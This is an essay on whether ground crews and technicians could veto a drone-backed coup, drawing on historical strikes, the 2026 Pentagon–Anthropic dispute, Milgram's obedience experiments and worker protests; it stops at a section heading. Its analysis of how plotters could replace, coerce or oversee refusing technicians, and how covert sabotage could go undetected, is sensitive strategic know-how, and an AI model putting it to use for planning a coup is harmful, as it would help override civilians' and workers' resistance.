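The people with the best chance of blocking a coup are those who clear flights, launch the drones and run the data links, like the stokers and Seoul's airspace officers. Cutting a data link may stop an attack if the drone needs the link to receive orders, but a drone with full lethal autonomy might carry on with its last instructions. Lethal autonomy therefore removes some support workers' power as well as soldiers'.

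Fuelling and arming crews come next. Air forces usually store live weapons away from their aircraft in peacetime, so plotters would have to order an unusual amount of loading shortly before the coup. Crews who guessed the reason could refuse. If they guessed too late, they could still stop a second wave, which would matter in a coup that needed repeated attacks or several days of patrols, but not if the president surrendered during the first flight.

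Inspectors, repair mechanics, overhaul workers and storekeepers could hamper a regime by stopping work, but only after a delay. The evidence suggests a delay of at least one or two weeks, and more often a month or longer. Most of that evidence comes from air forces at war, and a ruler who uses his drones mainly to watch and threaten people would wear them out more slowly. He could also strip some for parts, as Iran did. Iran's twenty-five working aircraft were far too few to fight Iraq, but that many might be enough for a ruler whose opponents have none.

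## Whether refusing technicians can be replaced or forced to work

A crew that refuses to launch drones can block a coup only if the plotters can't replace the crew in time or force it to work. Governments have faced much the same problem during strikes by skilled workers at power stations, railways and control towers, and although some found substitutes within hours, others never did.

### Berlin, 1920

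The Kapp Putsch is probably the most famous coup to fail because people stopped working. Early on 13 March 1920, a brigade of 5,000 to 6,000 men marched into Berlin on the orders of General Walther von Lüttwitz. The brigade belonged to the Freikorps, volunteer paramilitary units of mostly war veterans. Nearly all the army's senior commanders refused to defend the government, so the cabinet fled, and its Social Democratic members called a general strike. Wolfgang Kapp, a civil servant who had joined the plot, declared himself chancellor.

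The strike began in Berlin on 14 March and reached the rest of the country the next day. Up to 12 million people took part. Berlin lost its gas, water and electricity, and military units in the city could communicate only by courier. Most civil servants refused to work for Kapp. The plotters promised new elections and threatened strikers with the death penalty, but neither brought people back to work, and the coup collapsed on 17 March.

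Germany already had a corps for breaking such strikes. Otto Lummitzsch, an engineer and former officer, had founded the Technische Nothilfe ("technical emergency corps") in September 1919 to keep power stations, gasworks, waterworks and railways running. It first recruited from the army's and navy's technical units, and later took in many engineering students. Its members might well have sympathized with the plotters. Andreas Linhardt's *The Technische Nothilfe in the Weimar Republic* traces the corps to a Berlin division made up of Freikorps, most of which had little real loyalty to the republic.

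Berlin's utilities stopped anyway. The corps was less than six months old, and even in 1924 its almost 500,000 members amounted to only one for every 24 people who had joined the strike. A few thousand engineers in the right places might have restored some of the power, but they would have had to take over the power stations, waterworks and gasworks of a large city within three days.

Historians differ over how much credit the strike deserves. Schneider (2021), in *Der Generalstreik gegen den Kapp-Lüttwitz-Putsch im März 1920*, writes that the unions saved democracy with it. The website German History in Documents and Images also credits the officials in Berlin's ministries, who stayed loyal to the legal government. The officials were far fewer than the strikers and probably harder to replace, because Kapp needed people who knew how to run a ministry. Lüttwitz's own commanders also deserted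 him when he tried to hold on for a day after Kapp resigned.

The strike did not disarm the brigade. When a crowd heckled its men as they left Berlin, the soldiers opened fire with machine guns and killed twelve people. A general strike can make a capital ungovernable and still leave the plotters' soldiers as dangerous as before. Drones with their own generators and fuel would also remain dangerous.

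### The power stations of Northern Ireland

In May 1974, a much smaller group of workers proved impossible to replace. Unionists opposed Northern Ireland's new government, in which they had to share power with nationalists, and the Ulster Workers' Council called a strike against it. Most of the region's electricity came from one power station, Ballylumford, which had perhaps a few hundred workers. They cut its output in stages so that they could always threaten a worse blackout.

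The British army had its own engineers, but it concluded that it couldn't run the power stations without the managers and technical staff, who wouldn't work alongside soldiers. On 27 May, troops took over some petrol stations, since soldiers can pump petrol with very little training. The power-sharing government collapsed the next day, and the British government took back direct control.

The strikers had help that a drone crew might not have. Paramilitaries blocked roads and kept people from getting to work, and loyalist gunmen and bombers killed 39 civilians during the two weeks of the strike. It is easier to stop people working by force than to make them work, because someone blocking a road doesn't need to understand the work being stopped. The strike also brought down a government with an electoral mandate, which shows that workers who can stop a coup can use the same power against a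 lawful government.

### Strikes that substitutes defeated

About 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike on 3 August 1981, mainly over pay and hours. President Ronald Reagan gave them 48 hours to return and then dismissed 11,345 who hadn't. The Federal Aviation Administration replaced them with roughly 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who had stayed at work and 900 military controllers. Airlines flew about half their normal schedule at first, and soon about three quarters.

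There were about half as many substitutes as strikers, and all the substitutes already knew the job. The authority also had months to prepare, because the contract talks were visibly going badly. Rebuilding the workforce then took most of a decade, since new controllers need years of training. Reagan could accept this slow recovery because he needed to break a strike, and tired supervisors and fewer flights were enough to do it.

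In September 1944, the Dutch government in exile called a railway strike to help the Allied landings around Arnhem. About 30,000 railway workers stopped work, and most went into hiding, so the Germans couldn't force them back. Germany brought in its own railwaymen and ran the trains its army needed, but none for Dutch civilians. For several weeks it also banned food shipments to the cities in the west. The strike, the ban and a hard winter all contributed to the famine that followed, which killed about 20,000 people. The strike lasted until the liberation in May 1945.

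The Germans needed to do much less work than the strikers had been doing, because most of a railway's work is for passengers and trade, and an occupier can let that part stop. Similarly, a plotter who takes over a drone base could abandon training, routine patrols and border surveillance, and keep only the flights over the capital.

In August 2020, after a disputed election in Belarus, many employees of the state broadcaster went on strike against President Alexander Lukashenko. Reports of the number differ, but it seems to have been at least a hundred. Within days, Lukashenko said he had asked Russia for television staff. Viewers noticed captions using the Russian form of the country's name, but the channels stayed on the air and Lukashenko stayed in office. Lukashenko was helped by the fact that television equipment is much the same everywhere and most Belarusians understand Russian. A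 foreign ally could supply drone crews just as easily if both countries flew the same drones.

| Strike | Who stopped work | Substitutes | Service restored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1920 | Up to 12 million people | A new emergency corps, far too small | Berlin's utilities stayed off | The coup collapsed in four days |
| Northern Ireland, 1974 | Power workers, as part of a wider strike | The army, which judged that it couldn't run the stations | Some petrol sales | The government fell after two weeks |
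| United States, 1981 | About 13,000 controllers | Supervisors, non-strikers and the military, at once | About three quarters of flights | The union was finished |
| Netherlands, 1944–45 | About 30,000 railway workers | German railwaymen, early in the strike | Military trains | The occupation lasted until Germany's defeat |
| Belarus, 2020 | At least a hundred broadcasting staff | Russian television staff, within days | Nearly all broadcasts | The president stayed in power |

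In every case where strikers were successfully replaced, the replacements had learned the job before the strike began. A plotter would therefore look for people who already know how to launch a drone, and the manufacturer or an allied air force might be able to supply them.

Supervisors may matter most. In the 1981 US air traffic controllers' strike, they filled in at the radar screens, while in the 1974 Ulster strike, power station managers refused to help the army. Suppose a plotter needs 20 people to run a base that has 100 technicians and ten supervisors. If all ten supervisors side with him, he has to find only ten more people, and he doesn't have to fly anyone in. Technicians could therefore gain more by winning over the supervisors than by winning over another dozen colleagues.

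Even the Russian television staff would have arrived too late for a coup that was over by morning. Plotters who expect a refusal can arrange substitutes beforehand, as the American aviation authority did, but they have to explain to more people why the normal crew might not turn up.

### What AI guidance does to training time

AI could make it possible to replace technicians with people who don't already know the job. To service a drone, a technician has to know the procedure, carry it out by hand and recognize when something is wrong. Software can supply most of the knowledge of the procedure by showing a beginner which panel to open and which cable to connect.

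Suppose a course for loaders lasts ten weeks, with six weeks on procedures, three on practical work and one on tests. If AI guidance cuts the six weeks to one, and a plotter in a hurry skips the tests, the course takes four weeks. That is no use on the night of a coup. But suppose that the regime has enough trained loyalists and spare equipment to last six weeks into a strike. With the ten-week course, its drones would stand idle for four weeks before the replacements were ready. With the four-week course, they would never have to stop. (These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have published a trial of untrained people servicing armed drones with an AI's help.)

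AI guidance is less helpful for diagnosing faults. A good diagnostic system may draw on far more information about engines than any mechanic has, but it depends on sensor data and what the person at the aircraft reports. A beginner may not think to mention a faint smell of fuel or a wire that has rubbed against a bracket, as an experienced technician would. A plotter might accept a few drone crashes, but a mistake with explosives at his only launch site could end the coup.

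A plotter who relies on AI guidance also depends on the AI's supplier. In 2026, the US defence department found that changing suppliers can be very hard.

### The Pentagon replaces Anthropic

Until early 2026, Anthropic was the only AI provider in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Mint's *Anthropic shut out of US defence deals*, citing Bloomberg. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but the company refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave the department six months to stop using its products. The next day, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the US military kept using Claude in the war.

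Replacing Claude looked slow at first. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report from March, quoted the chief executive of a government contractor who thought certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. The software company Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, the platform the military uses for intelligence and targeting, because it had workflows built with Claude's coding tool. Some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel.

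The Pentagon said on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. That was 220 days after Hegseth's announcement and 39 days after his deadline, but much sooner than the contractor had estimated.

Accounts conflict on how smoothly the move away from Anthropic's tools went. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that about 90% of the work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago". But several people told the BBC that Claude was still part of Maven and still in use against Iran in the last week before the Pentagon's statement. MyJoyOnline's reprint of the BBC report, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, also quotes Lauren Kahn, an analyst and former defence official, who said the delay showed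 that such tools "are not just plug and play".

Michael had a strong incentive to make the change look easy, and some of the BBC's sources were contractors who may have had their own preferences. Both accounts could be partly true if Maven had moved most of its work to other models and kept Claude for the rest. Michael also said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. In March, an IT contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The models that could replace Claude had improved while the Pentagon was switching.

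This was easier than replacing workers who have walked out. Anthropic refused two uses but kept supplying Claude for everything else, so the Pentagon could build the new system while the old one still ran. If Claude had stopped working on 27 February, the military would have entered a war the next day without it. In March, according to Mint, the Pentagon's chief digital officer said that engineering work on the alternatives had begun and that even starting the phase-out would take more than a month.

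Anthropic may not have been able to switch Claude off, though. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found that the company had no backdoor access to models running in national security systems. In a separate case, the government gave up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate a model after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the appeals court in Washington thought it enough that the company trains the model and could in theory send updates. A supplier can therefore refuse to provide the next version of a model, but a plotter could still use the version already installed.

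A supplier can also build a refusal into the product before delivery. The appeals court's majority noted that Anthropic had admitted to putting restrictions into Claude that stop it from doing certain tasks, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Such a restriction would still work during a coup even if no employee was on duty, knew about it or dared to act. But a buyer who finds the restriction in testing can choose another supplier. Google, OpenAI and xAI signed contracts with the Pentagon during its dispute with Anthropic.

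Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute, and that the Pentagon now wanted several. Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) reported on one step in that direction at the end of August. A refusal in peacetime gives the buyer time to find alternatives, so the supplier may have no leverage left when a coup comes. Technicians who publicly pledge never to service drones for use against their own country run the same risk, because a plotter who isn't deterred by the pledge can use it to identify whom to replace.

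The courts gave Anthropic some protection from punishment but did not stop the government from replacing it. In August, Judge Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its criticism, but accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers. In September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

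### What force can get out of a technician

Before Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk, he also threatened to force it to provide its technology under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies to meet national defence needs. He didn't carry out the threat. The government might have been able to make the company hand over a finished model, but making it train a good new one would have been harder, because an outsider can't easily tell whether engineers are doing their best.

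Plotters are more likely to use armed force against technicians when they need a particular job done immediately. During Turkey's coup attempt in July 2016, soldiers went to the ground station of Türksat, the national satellite operator, near Ankara to take television channels off the air. They killed two employees, but the channels kept broadcasting. It isn't clear that the soldiers shot the men for refusing an order, but the deaths show that technicians at an important site can be in as much danger as soldiers confronting a coup. The killings also left the plotters with fewer people who knew how the station worked.

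An armed guard can make a technician come to work and do simple tasks with visible results, such as connecting a fuel hose, loading a missile onto its rail or launching a drone. Diagnosis, careful work and honest fault reports depend on the technician's willingness, because the guard can't see whether the technician looked properly for a crack, tightened a bolt enough or kept quiet about a warning light.

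Sabotage disguised as ordinary faults would badly hurt an air force over a year, but it may not stop a coup. Suppose a plotter launches ten drones, and one flight in 20 normally fails because of a technical fault. There is about a 9% chance that two or more of the ten will fail without any sabotage. A crew under armed guard could therefore ruin two flights without giving the plotter proof of sabotage, but he would still have eight drones. To ground nearly all ten, the crew would have to cause far more failures than anyone could put down to chance.

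The people whose refusal would stop a flight immediately are also among the easiest to force to work. A guard can order a technician to press the launch button or an officer to sign a flight clearance, and see at once whether they obey. It is harder to force an engineer to fix a broken data link, because he can spend an hour looking for the fault and only another engineer could tell whether he was trying.

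Workers are harder to threaten when many of them refuse. Kapp's threat to execute strikers failed partly because he could not execute 12 million people, whereas a threat against 20 technicians in one hangar is believable. Even so, restoring a service by force can take a lot of policing and lead to deaths. When Berlin's transport workers struck in November 1932, armed police rode on the few trams that management could run, but hardly any passengers boarded them. Strikers blocked the depots and tore up track, and the police killed four people and arrested more than 500.

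Milder pressure produces slower and less complete obedience. A Pentagon official told Reuters that staff were giving up Claude because "no one wants to end their career over this". Military Times reported that other staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. People with a stronger motive than keeping a useful tool might delay longer. But these staff risked only their jobs, and their delays at most postponed the result Hegseth wanted.

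A plotter who puts guards over his technicians also needs to trust the guards. If 30 technicians work each of three daily shifts and one guard can watch three technicians, he needs 30 guards who are willing to threaten people in their own uniform. He may have turned to drones because he couldn't find enough soldiers like that. Armed robots could do the guarding, but if they can only recognize whether a man is at his post, they can't tell whether he is doing the work properly, and human guards have the same problem.

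A plotter who forces technicians to work needs a loyal technician to check the quality of their work, unless an AI system can do so. The loyal technician could load the drones himself, but he may be more useful as an overseer. If the plotter needs 20 technicians and trusts only five, each of the five could oversee three others working under threat. Without those five, the plotter couldn't tell whether the other 15 were doing the work properly.

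## Whether people far from the violence refuse

A plotter needs guards and substitutes only if some of his technicians want to refuse. Many may not want to, because they work far from the violence and can tell themselves that someone else is responsible for the deaths.

Three things affect whether a technician refuses: how much of the harm he sees and hears, how responsible he thinks he is for the outcome, and what he expects to happen to him if he says no. Only the first is distance from the victim, though all three are easily lumped together as "distance".

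The psychologist Albert Bandura argued in *Selective Moral Disengagement* (2002) that people can excuse the harm they do by playing down their own part in it, playing down the damage, or blaming the victim.

### Milgram's shock machine

Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale University in 1961 and 1962 bear on all three. Milgram explained in *The Perils of Obedience* that each participant thought he was helping with a study of memory. The participant was the "teacher", and an actor played the "learner", who sat in a chair with an electrode on his wrist. The teacher tested the learner on word pairs and, after each wrong answer, pressed the next of 30 switches, which went up from 15 to 450 volts.

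The learner received no shocks. In most versions he grunted at 75 volts, demanded to leave at 150, screamed at 285 and fell silent soon afterwards. The experimenter told teachers who hesitated to go on, but couldn't punish anyone for stopping.

The psychiatrists Milgram consulted had expected about one person in a thousand to continue to the 450-volt shock. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963), 26 of 40 participants did. In a later variation, another actor pressed the switches while the participant only read out the word pairs, and 37 of 40 continued to the end. They excused themselves by saying that the man at the switch was responsible. Milgram thought that people who load ammunition were in much the same position.

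Refusals therefore fell from 35% to 7.5%. At the base with 100 technicians, where it takes 81 refusals to stop a coup, neither rate would be nearly enough. But if the plotter has only 25 technicians and needs 20 of them, six refusals will stop him. He could expect about nine refusals at the higher rate and about two at the lower.

Milgram ran more than 20 variations, and *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) collects the results from his archive. The middle column below is a rough guide, because most variations changed more than one thing.

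| What Milgram changed | What it mostly affected | Reached 450 volts |
|---|---|---|
| The learner was in another room and did not cry out | Distance from the victim | 26 of 40 |
| The learner shouted from another room | Distance from the victim | 25 of 40 |
| The learner sat in the same room | Distance from the victim | 16 of 40 |
| The participant held the learner's hand on the shock plate | Distance from the victim | 12 of 40 |
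| The learner was a friend or relative | Distance from the victim | 3 of 20 |
| Somebody else pressed the switches | Responsibility | 37 of 40 |
| The participant chose the voltage himself | Responsibility | 1 of 40 |
| The experimenter left the room | Cost of refusing | 9 of 40 |
| Two other teachers refused first | Cost of refusing | 4 of 40 |
| Two experimenters gave conflicting orders | Cost of refusing | 4 of 20 |

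The variation with the subsidiary task also put other "teachers" beside the participant, so their example could have caused some of the effect, though probably not much. When two actors urged the participant to obey but he still pressed the switches himself, 29 of 40 participants reached the end, only four more than when participants were alone. *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure* (Milgram, 1965) likewise concluded that obedient companions didn't increase compliance. If 29 is the right baseline, giving the switches to someone else still raised the number who reached the end by eight out of 40.

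Haslam and colleagues also found that an indirect role raised obedience after adjusting for the other changes. But only one variation gave participants such a role, so they couldn't separate its effect from that of anything else peculiar to that group of 40 people. The participants may also have thought that stopping wouldn't help the learner, because one of the others could have read out the words. A technician who is easy to replace may reason the same way.

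### Why the participants went on

Critics say that many participants doubted the shocks were real, and that the experimenter often pressed them harder than his script allowed. Both criticisms make it risky to treat 65% as a general rate of obedience. They matter less for the comparison between variations, unless the participants who only read out words were also more sceptical about the shocks.

Don Mixon, a psychologist whose work Blass (1999) reviewed, argued that participants trusted the experimenter when he told them that the shocks were painful but not dangerous. Mixon had described the procedure to people and asked how many participants would go to the end. Nobody predicted complete obedience when he made the danger plain, but 90% did when he played it down.

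The sociologist V. Lee Hamilton replied that the participants pressed the switches anyway. She thought they were more like employees who make an unsafe product, trusting that their company wouldn't endanger its customers, than like soldiers ordered to shoot civilians. If she was right, the experiments are a better guide to technicians, who may assume a flight is routine, than to soldiers.

Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity*, gave a different explanation, which its supporters call "engaged followership". They argued that people follow an authority when they identify with it and it presents a vicious act as virtuous, rather than obeying blindly. On this account, Milgram's participants continued because they believed in science. A mechanic who believed he was saving the country from traitors would then keep loading drones even if he could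 see the bodies. One who despised the plotter might refuse even from a thousand miles away.

Experimental support for this account is mixed. *Engaged followership and toxic science* (Birney, Reicher and colleagues, 2022) reports on an online imitation of Milgram's experiment. In two of its studies, participants went further when they thought they were helping neuroscience than when they thought they were helping social science, but a third study didn't reproduce the difference.

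Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, are more critical. They point out that expert raters thought members of one of Milgram's most obedient groups would have identified more with the learner than with the experimenter. They also cite research in which people obeyed just as often when they thought the experiment was a commercial marketing test. They prefer Milgram's own explanation, that people under orders stop seeing themselves as responsible for what they do.

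The explanations make similar predictions about a technician who respects his commander, but their predictions diverge for one who thinks his commander is a crook. In a coup, many technicians would think that. If the government could still broadcast, they would also receive contradictory orders, and most people in Milgram's experiments stopped when the authorities disagreed.

### What later experiments have tested

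Blass found that between 28% and 91% of participants obeyed fully in standard versions of Milgram's obedience experiment. The lowest figure came from Australia, where Kilham and Mann had 50 people take orders from someone who seemed to be another volunteer. Their study also tested people who passed on the order to give a shock, a role closer to a technician's. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) reports that in earlier research such intermediaries obeyed more often than the people who delivered the shocks.

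Researchers repeating Milgram's experiment now usually stop at 150 volts for ethical reasons. In Grzyb and Dolinski's recent experiment in Poland, 36 of 40 people in the usual role reached 150 volts, compared with 31 of 40 who had first spent about eight minutes teaching the learner his word pairs. The difference could easily be chance, though the second group also needed more prompting. Modern replications confirm that most people will go as far as 150 volts when a professor tells them to, but can't show how many would continue to the maximum shock. Nobody seems to have repeated Milgram's variation with the subsidiary task in full.

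Caspar and colleagues used real but mildly painful shocks, and scanned people's brains while they gave or relayed the order. Brain areas associated with empathy responded less to the victim's pain than they had in people who delivered shocks themselves. That fits Milgram's result, but the team had usable scans from only 23 people and took the comparison from an earlier experiment. A weaker brain response also doesn't necessarily mean that someone is more willing to obey.

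In a second study, people gave orders either to a human or to a simple robot. One of their electrical responses to the victim's pain was stronger when the robot carried out the order. This is slight evidence, but it is relevant to autonomous weapons. A technician who arms a lethal autonomous drone has no one at the controls to blame, as Milgram's participants had with the man at the switch. He can still blame whoever ordered the attack, but he may be the last person to touch the weapon before it kills someone. Some technicians may find that harder to live with than loading a bomb for a pilot.

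### People who stood close and did not refuse

Being close to violence often doesn't make people refuse to take part, though it should if distance makes them obey. *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process* (Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo, 2005) compared execution teams, support teams, and guards who had no part in executions at prisons in three Southern US states. The sample was nearly 250 people, according to the Death Penalty Information Center, an American non-profit.

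The researchers used a questionnaire to measure eight ways people excuse harm. Staff could approve or reject each of its 19 statements. One statement, quoted in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, was that murderers have lost the right to live because of the nature of their crimes. The executioners were the most inclined to justify the killing and to deny personal responsibility for it. The uninvolved guards showed little of this tendency, and the support teams showed even less.

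These support teams are a poor model for aircraft mechanics because their job was to comfort the prisoner and the families, and they did nothing that made the execution possible. The medical technicians who insert the needles are more like a ground crew. Osofsky had earlier interviewed some of these technicians, among 50 death-row staff, most of whom worked there by choice, according to Psychiatric News' *Researcher Enters Minds Of Death-Row Officers* (2001).

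That choice makes the results hard to interpret, since people who already approved of executions may have been more willing to join the team. The study also measured attitudes only among people who stayed, so it doesn't show how many had refused. But it does suggest that the people closest to a killing can find ways to justify continuing, and that people further away have less to justify.

A much worse case is Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of mostly middle-aged German policemen in occupied Poland. On 13 July 1942, at Józefów, Major Wilhelm Trapp told nearly 500 of them that they had to shoot the town's Jewish women, children and old people. He offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it, and about a dozen stepped forward. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning estimated that another 10 to 20% of the men in the firing squads later got out of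 the shooting by asking or slipping away. The rest kept shooting until the battalion had killed about 1,500 people.

These men saw their victims' faces, fired the shots themselves and had their commander's permission to refuse, but at least 80% of those in the firing squads kept shooting. That is a far higher proportion than obeyed in Milgram's experiment when participants had to hold the learner's hand on the plate. Browning attributed much of this to conformity, since a man who stepped out left the shooting to his comrades. Another historian, Daniel Goldhagen, blamed a murderous antisemitism that he thought most Germans shared. On either account, being close to the victims does little to stop people who care more about their unit than about the victims. Soldiers in a coup face their own countrymen, which should make them readier to refuse, unless the plotters have persuaded them that these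 people are enemies.

### The railways

German railwaymen were further from the killing but just as necessary to it. According to Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, the deportation system carried more than half of the Holocaust's victims to their deaths. The historian Raul Hilberg, whose essays appear in *German Railroads, Jewish Souls*, considered the railways an essential part of the "machinery of destruction" and typical of the amoral bureaucracy behind it.

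Ignorance explains little of this. The Jewish Virtual Library, drawing on Hilberg, reports that the railways did not keep the transports strictly secret. People on passing trains could clearly see the chimneys at Auschwitz, which were visible from 12 miles away at night. *Shock Treatment*, a 2015 article about a restaging of Milgram's experiments, cites recent research on Nazi officials in general that suggests they knew what they were doing and believed in it.

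German railwaymen never stopped the deportations by refusing to take part. Each contributed only a timetable, a signal or a few hours at the controls, so it was easy to think of the result as someone else's work. Blocking the trains would also have been hard. On a typical day in 1941 and 1942, only two of the railway's roughly 30,000 services were deportation trains, so a few willing crews could have kept them running even if most railwaymen had refused.

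From 1942, Dutch railway staff carried Jews to the transit camp at Westerbork and on towards the border. Many of the same people joined the railway strike of September 1944, though their jobs were no closer to the victims than before. This time, a legitimate authority had told them to stop, and each of them could expect the others to stop too.

### The engines at East Kilbride

Distance did not prevent a refusal in Scotland. On 11 September 1973, Chile's armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende, and Hawker Hunter jets bombed his palace. A few days later, Robert Somerville, a shop steward at the Rolls-Royce factory in East Kilbride, proposed a motion condemning the junta, and his union meeting passed it. Jacobin's *Grounding Pinochet* (2018) reports that the factory was by then the only one in the world that serviced the Hunter's engines.

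The workers first could act on the motion in 1974, when four engines arrived for overhaul. According to IAMAW's *Once Upon a Time in Chile (and Scotland)*, an article from a machinists' union, an inspector learned from the paperwork that the engines belonged to the Chilean air force. The workers refused to touch them. The Herald (2018) reports that the refusal lasted until 1978, when the engines disappeared overnight. Workers' Liberty, a socialist group, says instead that pressure from the company, the Labour government and union officials forced the workers to give up, and that they left the bolts loose and the engines outdoors without protection against rust.

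Nobody has established how much the boycott hurt the air force. Jacobin claims that it grounded most of the force for years, while Left Foot Forward's *A Scottish boycott grounded half the Chilean air force for four years* (2015) says half. A Hunter has one engine, so the four engines in the factory could have grounded only four aircraft. For the larger claims to be true, many more engines in Chile must have been due for overhaul with no other plant able to do the work. That is possible if East Kilbride was the only such plant, but the claims come from sympathetic accounts written decades later.

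The boycott also came too late to affect the coup, as one would expect of overhaul work. The workers didn't know what they had achieved. The STUC, Scotland's trade union federation, describes the boycott as "a matter of conscience". Chile's government later thought it important enough to give Somerville and two colleagues, Bob Fulton and John Keenan, its highest honour for foreign civilians.

These men only repaired engines, some 7,000 miles from the victims. They still felt responsible, partly because the junta was persecuting trade unionists like themselves. They also risked much less than a mechanic in Santiago, who could have expected prison or worse for refusing to service a Hunter. The workers in East Kilbride had a union behind them and lived under a government that would not shoot them for refusing.

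### Google, Microsoft and the Pentagon

Software engineers are usually even further from the people their work may harm. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, which helped the Pentagon analyse drone video. Google gave up the work and adopted principles that limited its military business, as Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026) recalls. But Maven continued with other suppliers, and the military was still using it in 2026. Google has since rebuilt its defence business, and in 2025 it dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons.

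Protesters at Microsoft seemed to win a more specific concession in 2025. They had campaigned for months against the company's work for the Israeli military, and Microsoft had dismissed several of them. In September, it cut off an Israeli intelligence unit from some of its cloud and AI services. The protests don't fully explain the decision, because *The Guardian* had just reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The unit had reportedly begun moving the data elsewhere before Microsoft acted.

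In April 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon. They warned in a letter that harmful uses might otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them" (News India Times, *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*). Google signed a classified agreement at about the same time. Common Dreams' *600+ Workers Protest as Google Signs $200 Million Secret Pentagon AI Warfare* (2026) cites a report that the deal gives the company no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. The deal also reportedly requires Google to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, which could remove any refusals engineers had built into the product.

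Some employees then left. In June, Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* that a director had resigned over the contracts. In October, the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned from Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, as Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) relays a BBC report that several others had recently left or were unhappy about the military work. The agreement still seems to be in place.

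The 2026 letter is good evidence that people can feel responsible for harm they will never see. Its signatories wrote that their "proximity to this technology creates a responsibility", so they felt responsible because they were close to the tool, not to the victim. A drone mechanic is at least as close to his tool as they are to theirs. But the 600 signatories are well under 1% of Google's workforce, and signing a letter is much easier than stopping work.

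Engineers who resign give up more than those who stay, but resigning may do less to stop a coup. An engineer who leaves in June can't refuse an order in October, and the company will probably replace her with someone less likely to object. Engineers' protests have mostly come in peacetime or during wars abroad, and none has tested whether they would cut off a data link during a coup at home.

### How distance makes refusing easier

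Technicians who work far from the victims have less motive to refuse, but refusing is easier if their commander is also far away. Milgram's obedience experiments showed both effects, at about the same size. When participants had to hold the learner's hand on the shock plate, 12 of 40 went on to give the strongest shock, compared with 25 of 40 when the learner was in another room. When the experimenter left the room, the number fell from 25 to nine.

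Milgram thought participants dreaded seeming rude or arrogant if they defied the experimenter to his face. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis in which about 55% of people went to the end when stopping meant an open clash with him, and about 11% when it didn't. In his 1974 book, *Obedience to Authority*, Milgram also described participants who secretly gave the weakest shock once the experimenter had left, while assuring him by telephone that they were following instructions. A technician who falsely reports a fault is disobeying in much the same covert way.

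Suppose that a person refuses whenever his motive is stronger than the cost. A soldier at a barricade might have a motive of 8, because he can see the crowd, and a cost of 6, because his officer is beside him. A technician alone in a hangar might have a motive of only 3, but if he can blame a faulty pump, his cost might be 1. Both refuse. If an officer who understands pumps stands behind the technician, the cost rises to 5 and he loads the drone. (The numbers are invented, and no experiment seems to have varied both kinds of distance in a real armed force.)

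Technicians differ in how far they are from the victims and from their commanders. An engineer who runs a data link from another city may be far from both. A loader on a guarded base is far from the victims but close to his officers, the combination that makes refusal least likely. The mechanics who reportedly refused to arm aircraft at Doshan Tappeh were also on a military base, but many technicians had marched with the protesters that week, so the likely victims were people they knew.

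Milgram's participants also risked far less by refusing than technicians would in a coup. They faced only an awkward conversation, and most still couldn't bring themselves to refuse. If the penalty is a firing squad, a technician has even more reason to hide a refusal, but also more reason to obey.

A hidden refusal can't embolden anyone else, and Milgram's obedience experiments suggest that seeing others refuse has a large effect. When participants saw two actors openly refuse to continue giving shocks and come to no harm, 36 of 40 stopped too. This changed behavior more than varying how close the learner or the experimenter was to the participant.

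Ground crews far from the violence may still find out who its victims are. A mechanic with a phone can watch the crowd that his drones are circling, and he may recognize his sister's street. In a variation of Milgram's obedience experiment, only three of 20 participants continued to the maximum shock when the person they believed they were shocking was a friend or relative. Plotters have an obvious reason to cut the mobile network, since their opponents could use it to organize. Cutting it would also keep ground crews from finding out who was below the drones.

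## How group size, selection and secrecy change the chance of a veto

The chance that a crew can block a coup depends on how many people it has, how many of them the plotter needs, and how willing each one is to refuse. A simple model can combine these factors, but its numbers are invented, so it only illustrates the argument.

### A thousand soldiers and twenty technicians

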